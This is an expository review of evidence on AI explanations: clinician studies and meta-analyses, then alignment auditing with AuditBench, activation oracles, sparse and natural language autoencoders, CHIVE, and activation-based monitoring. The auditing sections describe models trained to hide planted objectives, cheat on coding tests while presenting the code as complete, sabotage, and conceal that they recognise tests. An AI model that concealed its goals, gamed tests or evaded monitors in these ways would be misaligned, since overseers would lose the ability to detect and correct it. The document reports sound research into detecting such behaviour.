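Nicolson and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They measure reliance by how far a person's estimate moves towards the model's:

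$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees that the model's estimate is 220 and changes her answer to 213, the weight she gives the model's estimate is 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, which was not a significant change.

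Giving the model's estimate a high weight is bad if that estimate is worse than the person's own. Nicolson and colleagues therefore call reliance appropriate when people use the model's estimate if it is better than theirs and disregard it if it is worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference. Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own answers. The clinicians' reported trust in the model fell, if anything, but the change was not significant.

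Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong pattern. The task was unusual because sonographers normally estimate fetal age from measurements. Some also found that the model's explanations didn't match how they judged an image.

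Other medical studies are just as divided. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, includes ten studies of how explanations affected clinicians' attitudes. Attitudes related to trust improved in four, worsened in three and did not change in three. Some of the declines were desirable because the system was explaining incorrect advice. If a study reports only average trust, readers could mistake a desirable decline for evidence that the explanations failed.

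### Reviews and workplace trials

The same review found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. These counts don't reflect each study's size or quality, which a meta-analysis can take into account.

The most recent large meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combines 33 studies from 27 articles, all of them experiments in which people chose between categories. Predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Adding explanations to predictions improved it by 0.09 standard deviations compared with predictions alone, based on 7,706 participants. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is slightly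 less than one percentage point.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation and selective reporting. Compared with predictions alone, explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations did not differ significantly.

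Senoner and colleagues' effects were about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, using the same calculation as for the apartment experiments and assuming two groups of equal size. The factory result is about eleven times Haag's average. Both results can be right, because the average covers very different tasks, and probably few of them offered a heatmap that people could check so easily. A company with a different kind of task therefore shouldn't expect a similar gain.

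Haag's analysis covers accuracy but not trust, and it includes laboratory and online experiments as well as professional work. Few trials have tested explanations in people's ordinary jobs. The factory experiment came close, with real workers, real products and a copy of the inspection interface, but the researchers chose the pictures and made defects more common than usual.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a large workplace trial at Alibaba with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while the others handled every chat themselves. The trial measured the effect of introducing the agent, so it can't show whether explanations of the agent's decisions would have helped the workers who supervised it.

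Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found 274 trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, published between 2023 and mid-2026. The 274 include trials that had nothing to do with explanations, and only 68 took place in real working conditions. Researchers in only 51 trials examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access to it.

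Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of assistance at a given time into two parts:

$$\text{total effect}=\text{immediate effect}+\text{habituation effect}$$

The immediate effect is what happens when someone first gets the assistance, and the habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes. The same distinction applies to explanations. Suppose heatmaps improved accuracy by five points on the first day, but after a month of mostly correct predictions people had stopped checking them and lost four of those points. The lasting benefit would be one point. A short experiment would measure only the five-point gain, and the factory workers in Switzerland used their heatmaps for no more than 35 minutes.

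## AI agents looking for behaviours planted in language models

Clinicians and factory workers judge a model one prediction at a time, while an auditor examines the whole model for hidden or unintended behaviour, often without knowing what kind of fault to expect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could do this by giving four teams a language model with a planted objective. Three of the teams found it.

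The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, made by the AI company Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it acquired the objective. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to the study, reward models had 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice a resulting behaviour such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

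### Why agents took the teams' place

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. The fraud experiments, which had three analysts, had the same problem. An auditing agent, a language model given tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model, can start over as often as researchers like.

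Anthropic's agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first idea, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Both rates may be lower on other models, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. Anthropic also warns that the agent sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, which makes it a less reliable stand-in for human auditors.

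### Fifty-six models and 11,648 audits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 unwanted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the context. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another responds to impossible programming problems with code that merely passes the tests, and presents it as a complete solution.

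The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations produced 56 models.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model then judged whether any of them was right. The experiment tested 56 models with chat alone and with each of 12 added tools, running each combination 16 times. This made 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could do.

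The scoring was generous because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A company auditing its own model would have to investigate all ten guesses. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to conclude that nothing was wrong. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would raise a false alarm.

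### Reading a model's internal activity

Five of the 12 tools in AuditBench use the model's internal activity. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of patterns from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *d<sub>i</sub>* is one pattern in the dictionary, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes nearly all the *a<sub>i</sub>* to zero, so only a few patterns, or features, describe each token. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. In AuditBench, the tool gave the agent the labels of the features that were strongest while the model read 50 general questions, after filtering out any that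 looked like noise.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in sentences instead of labels. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained to play the word game Taboo, which hints at the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle could report both the game and the secret word from that model's activations. An oracle's answers are easier to read than a list of features, but they can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that oracles they trained themselves sometimes made up answers with complete confidence.

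Two of the other tools steer the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to push its answers towards a quality such as honesty. The fifth, the logit lens, converts activations from partway through the model into the words they would produce.

### Success rates

The table shows how often the agent found the planted behaviour, averaged over all 56 models. The agent could read results from Petri, an automated tester that holds conversations based on a standard list of scenarios.

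| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Choosing how answers begin, automated | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In the automated version, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results. Without the second model, text completion was no better than chat alone.

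Much of the best tool's lead probably comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. That tool, automated text completion, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The four groups are equal in size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may well reproduce some of that material when it continues a text, but natural faults seldom come with such documents.

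The five interpretability tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, which had been trained on documents and had received the weaker training against admitting their planted behaviours. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered success by 11 points, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, the interpretability tools changed the average by less than a point. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained models with the stronger training were the hardest to audit. On them, nine of all 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

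The averages also conceal large differences between behaviours. If the agent had a 35.5% chance of success on every model, 16 runs on the same model would almost certainly include at least one success:

$$1-(1-0.355)^{16}\approx 0.999$$

Using chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. More runs would help little with a behaviour the agent almost never finds, and 16 runs produce 160 guesses that somebody has to check. Sixteen runs on one model, like repeated decisions by one fraud analyst, count for much less than 16 independent tests, so differences of a point or two between tools mean little.

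Individual tools could make a large difference. With chat alone, the agent found planted scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on the version of the model that was easiest to audit. This rose to 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features related to AI governance, and to 14 with activation oracles. No interpretability tool helped the agent find another planted behaviour, favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when the agent had the model write users' messages automatically, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

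### Evidence the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model that was told the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output pointed towards it. In another, Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses at the behaviour from the output alone. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

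A judge that is given the answer has the same advantage as the simulated users that started with a list of bad words. It only has to recognise a clue, whereas the agent has to work out what the clue means. The researchers used such a judge to choose settings for several of the tools, including how strictly to filter the sparse autoencoder's features, because a full set of audits for every design choice would have cost too much. Those tools may therefore be better suited to a judge that has the answer than to an agent that has to find it.

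The agent sometimes did not use a helpful tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. On the document-planted behaviours that the automated version of the tool reliably revealed, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. When the agent could choose how the model's answer began, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

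Other tools created false leads. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real one. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern serious sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they tested ideas taken from Petri, such as the idea that the model was trying to preserve itself. With Petri, the agent detected deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected the animal-welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60.

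The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". That was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model wrote code just to pass the tests. Another model grows peppier over a conversation. Petri's summaries described its rising enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

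### Comparison with human difficulties

Some of these failures resemble those of people in earlier studies who also had the evidence on the screen and did not recognise what it meant. Most students who clicked on the faulty line of a program kept searching, and some data scientists explained away the spike at age 38.

The causes may still differ. Practitioners with charts seem to have stopped early because the charts looked like an adequate answer. The agent could not stop early, because the researchers kept prompting it until it had used its 25,000 tokens. A human auditor misled by a tool might also trust it less the next time, but the agent started each run with no memory of the others. AuditBench had no human auditors, so it can't show whether people would leave the same tools unused or follow the same false leads.

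Anthropic already uses auditing agents to examine its new models, so an agent is sometimes the real user of a tool rather than a substitute for a person. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about which tools would help a similar agent than about which would help a human team.

### Stronger agents and easier tools

Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents improve, and they think further work on the tools would probably raise the success rates.

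In the closest test of a stronger agent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 game, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any of the conditions they tried. The main problem was probably missing information rather than the agent's poor use of it. The autoencoder had features for individual symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained it only on general text, whereas Anthropic's earlier agent had succeeded only with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model it was investigating.

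Sonnet 4.6 did better with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of a language model. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent without access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with this tool and in under 3% without it. The descriptions sometimes identified an odd answer as an instance of a known reward-model bias, which was the connection the agent needed to make.

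Even the stronger agent did worse when it could search all the training data than when it could search only the early data, which contained the documents about the Oxford study. With all the data available, it mostly searched the later stages of training, apparently because it assumed that bad behaviour starts there.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) left even less for the agent to interpret. They used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that lets a model describe its own behaviour when asked. On an apparently earlier version of AuditBench, the standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best interpretability tool. The add-on produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, so the agent often missed an answer that was available to it.

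The add-on may be less useful for natural faults, since it learned from planted ones. When Shenoy and colleagues put two of the AuditBench behaviours into the original model before training the add-on, correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% of answers to 8% and 10%. They also tried the add-on on a copy of the 2025 game's model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. With the add-on, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 odd behaviours instead of 2, but never mentioned the objective behind them.

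### How the planting affects the result

A short, concentrated round of training can leave obvious traces inside a model, which may make planted behaviours unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

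How well the tools revealed a quirk still varied widely with how the researchers planted it. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data instead of adding them in a separate round of training afterwards. They were generally much harder to find when a new model had learned them by imitating the answers of a model that already had them. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect might differ in larger ones.

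Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that some training methods damage a model's ability to hold a normal conversation. Across 19 of the models with harmless quirks, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore work on a healthy one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

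Some of AuditBench's models had an unintended fault. After finishing an answer, they added an invented reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts, and a more specific check found the fault in 20.3% of them. Nearly all of the affected transcripts involved models that had received the stronger training against admitting their planted behaviours. On average, 11.2% of the examples in that training data had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The fault was visible in the models' ordinary output, so finding it did not require the interpretability tools.

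## Explaining language-model behaviour that nobody planted

The invented user replies in AuditBench's models were accidental, as real faults usually are, so a tool that explains only planted behaviours would be of little use to a developer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Adam Karvonen and three colleagues tested three explanation tools on odd behaviours that arose in ordinary conversations. They had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail, since Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and the other three had helped develop the natural language autoencoder.

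### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

One of the behaviours came from Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model made by Google. A user asked it to explain an animation script that contained this function:

$$\text{randomNum}(\textit{max},\textit{min})=\lfloor r\times\textit{max}\rfloor+\textit{min}$$

Here *r* is a random number from 0 up to 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range. When the researchers renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, only one of 30 responses contained the error. Names like "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of doing the arithmetic.

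A program called CHIVE runs such investigations automatically. It gives a model thousands of prompts, about 91% of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays fixed. It then proposes possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and collects 30 new responses per edit. Another model counts how many still show the behaviour. A full investigation involves 10 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1.90.

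The causes vary. One model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

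### Which claims count as true

Nobody knows the complete cause of a natural behaviour, so Karvonen and colleagues do not treat CHIVE's explanations as correct answers. They use the results of the edits instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If *k* is the number of responses out of 30 that show the behaviour, the measured change is

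$$\Delta=\left|\frac{k_{\text{edited}}}{30}-\frac{k_{\text{original}}}{30}\right|$$

A claim counts as true if Δ, the change in the rate, is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The researchers discard claims that fall in between. Renaming Gemma's parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim counts as true.

The gap between the two limits excludes most chance results. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. Two batches of 30 responses would typically differ by about 13 points, but a difference of 50 points or more would occur less than once in 5,000 tries. Labelling a claim false is less reliable, because an edit that really lowered the rate from 65% to 35% would appear to change it by 15 points or less about one time in nine. To catch such errors, the researchers ran every edit again and kept only the claims for which the result was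 the same, roughly 90% of them.

They also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once. They wanted to exclude behaviour that no reader could be expected to predict, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. The false claims are hard to dismiss on sight, because each describes a cause that the investigating model had selected as worth testing.

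### Three tools and no improvement

The test is a form of forward simulation. A predictor agent reads the conversation and a claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has nothing else. In the other conditions, it can use one tool up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The table shows the AUC for the claims about Gemma. Here, AUC is the chance that the agent gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one.

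| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, and no tool helped there either. Allowing more or fewer uses of a tool made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

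The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, an overall drop of about two points.

The tools' output usually covered both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims by having a language model search the descriptions that the natural language autoencoder had produced. Only three claims (0.6%) had a description stating that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Searching the descriptions for every position in the conversation raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the low figure was not simply due to the agent looking in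 the wrong places.

Weaker hints were common but added little. At least one description seemed to support the claim for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If true and false claims are equally common, finding such a hint raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to about 61%. The agent gained less than this because most of the hints repeated what it could already see in the conversation. Adding them to its original prediction raised the AUC by 0.001.

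A plausible description can also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The agent concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known example, and lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the agent had identified where the name came from.

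The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes helped because of what they left out. For example, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the agent correctly predicted that the added requirement would not change the recommendation.

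### Why planted behaviours stand out

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find some planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow training on one behaviour leaves content in a model's activations that does not belong in the conversation. In the model trained to play Taboo, the secret word is active just as it starts its answer, although nobody has mentioned the word. An investigator can find it by listing the concepts in a tool's output and crossing out those that also appear in the prompt.

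That method fails on the range error. The cause was a parameter named "max", which is visible in the prompt, so an investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports the concept of a maximum. The hospital tag in the X-ray studies was hard to find partly because the pictures people checked might not contain it, but here the cause appears in the prompt among hundreds of other ordinary details.

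The experiments by Szablewski and colleagues fit this account, because the tools did worse when the quirk was planted less directly. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and 5.6% of the time when the imitated model had learned it from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suggest that specially written training texts leave behind an unnatural style, which a model doesn't pick up if it sees only another model's ordinary-sounding answers.

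Diluting the training data is not enough to make a planted behaviour realistic. When the researchers mixed the texts about a quirk with an equal amount of unrelated material, activation oracles did substantially worse in two of eight cases, substantially better in two and about the same in four. Changing the source of the training examples also affected the scores, even when the quirk and its strength stayed the same. Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference, so the large differences between training methods are probably not just noise.

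The ranking of the methods also changed between quirks and sometimes between base models. A tool's score on one planted model is therefore largely a matter of luck, as the paper's title suggests. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many ways, including by imitation, and matching the models on how often they show the behaviour. AuditBench used several training methods but did not match its models in this way.

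The best results generally came from tools that compared the altered model's activations with those of the model it was made from. A developer investigating a natural fault, like the engineer with the arthritis model, often has no faultless version to use for comparison.

Still, the tests of planted and natural behaviours are hard to compare directly because they involve different tasks. An agent in AuditBench has to discover an unknown behaviour, while a predictor in the CHIVE test already knows the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to judge whether the cause is real. The tools may be better at suggesting ideas than at choosing between them. A fairer comparison would include questions about prompt edits for planted behaviours too.

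### Limits of the test

The predictors could read the model's activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason for this rule, since an agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to doing the same. But the rule excludes methods practitioners can use, such as steering. All three tools also work from activations, so the test can't show whether tools that trace the model's internal connections would do better.

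The test is itself a proxy task, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues reply that some proxy is unavoidable, because developers most need these tools when they have no other way to check the answer. For example, they may want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, developers have less reason to trust it when they can't check its answers.

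This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the two kinds of question are alike. Every true claim in the test has a cause that an edit to the prompt can remove. A fault that comes from bad training data may have no such cause, and a tool that reads activations could be more useful for that kind of fault. The test also leaves out behaviours that occur less than 30% of the time, which could include some of the most serious ones.

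No people took part. A language model reads every word of a long conversation, so a tool that only repeats what the conversation contains gives it no new information. A person who had overlooked the default setting on Twitch might learn something from the same output. People might also do worse than the agents. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations that clearly helped language models hardly helped human readers.

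The missing connections might be present in the activations even though current tools do not reveal them. If so, CHIVE's results could be used to train better tools. In related work, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own earlier answers. On new behaviours, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so the results gave no evidence that models have special access to the causes of their own behaviour.

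They also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words and used other language models to simulate readers. The explanations helped weak simulated readers predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look helpful or harmful by choosing weak or strong simulated readers.

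### Debugging real models

The best evidence that these tools have practical value comes from work on released models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They report that the tool helped them diagnose several behaviours and find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They checked these findings with other methods.

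The researchers' published cases include one of ordinary debugging, in which a model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. They used the tool to trace this to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Nobody planted this bug, and editing the prompt alone would not have revealed its source.

Karvonen and colleagues asked whether investigators had needed the tool to think of such causes. They described each of four published cases without giving its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the cases were published. Each model made ten attempts per case, and the table shows how often the published cause was its first guess or among its first three.

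| Behaviour | Cause found with the tool | Opus 4.1: first / first three | Opus 4.5: first / first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Faulty translated training examples | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer but ignores a calculator's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer and trusted it | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Had chosen a rhyme word in advance | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
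| Keeps stating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | Had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The published cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 attempts. This is strong evidence that these causes were not very surprising, although the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions and may have unintentionally included helpful details. The tool could still have been useful, because someone with three good guesses has to find out which is right, and for the Russian answers Opus 4.5 put the right cause first only three times in ten. A tool that singled out the right cause could save a lot of searching, but the tools failed to do this in the CHIVE test, at least for causes in the prompt.

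Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose beyond interpretability itself. They judge the work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the evidence shows that the action works. Their checklist also includes testing methods in realistic settings and showing that they beat simpler ones, such as changing the prompt.

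The Russian answers meet part of this standard, because the cause points to a specific repair. But the case doesn't include a comparison with an engineer who had the same description and no tool. If that engineer would have checked the training data anyway, the tool changed only how long the diagnosis took. Orgad and colleagues cite a more complete example from robotics, where researchers used influence functions to identify harmful training demonstrations and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues think the field rewards practical demonstrations too little, though they don't demand immediate uses from all research. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

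Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation used for debugging should make a claim that a test could disprove. CHIVE's account of the range error makes such a claim, because it would have been wrong if renaming the parameters had left the error in place. Descriptions of activations often make no testable prediction. Lee and colleagues also describe a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data with a sparse autoencoder. The feature no longer worked when the model read ordinary web text, so a repair based on it could have failed in use.

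Training can also reward natural language autoencoders for descriptions that contain false details. It rewards accurate reconstruction because, as Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is true. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative method, which judges a description by the whole range of activations that would fit it, kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

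In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the tool on tasks closer to real audits, such as detecting when a model makes something up without disclosing it or whether a hint misled the model. Performance on every task improved early in training, but longer training made some results worse. They also developed versions that produce fewer false claims and work better on long conversations.

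### Anthropic's use of the tools

Anthropic wants interpretability tools for monitoring models as well as for auditing them before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that the company needs them to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in use. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations.

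Such a monitor can be useful even if it is unreliable on its own. Suppose one monitor reads a model's written output and misses 10% of serious problems, while another reads its activations and misses 50%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss only 5%. A monitor's task is also easier than that of the agents in the CHIVE test, because it only has to detect a sign of trouble, not identify the cause.

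Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain entire networks and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The team also investigates incidents in which Claude models have done something harmful. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced its decision. The tools in the CHIVE test did not help identify those influences, but investigators can often find them without the tools if they can recreate the situation, change one detail at a time and run the model again.
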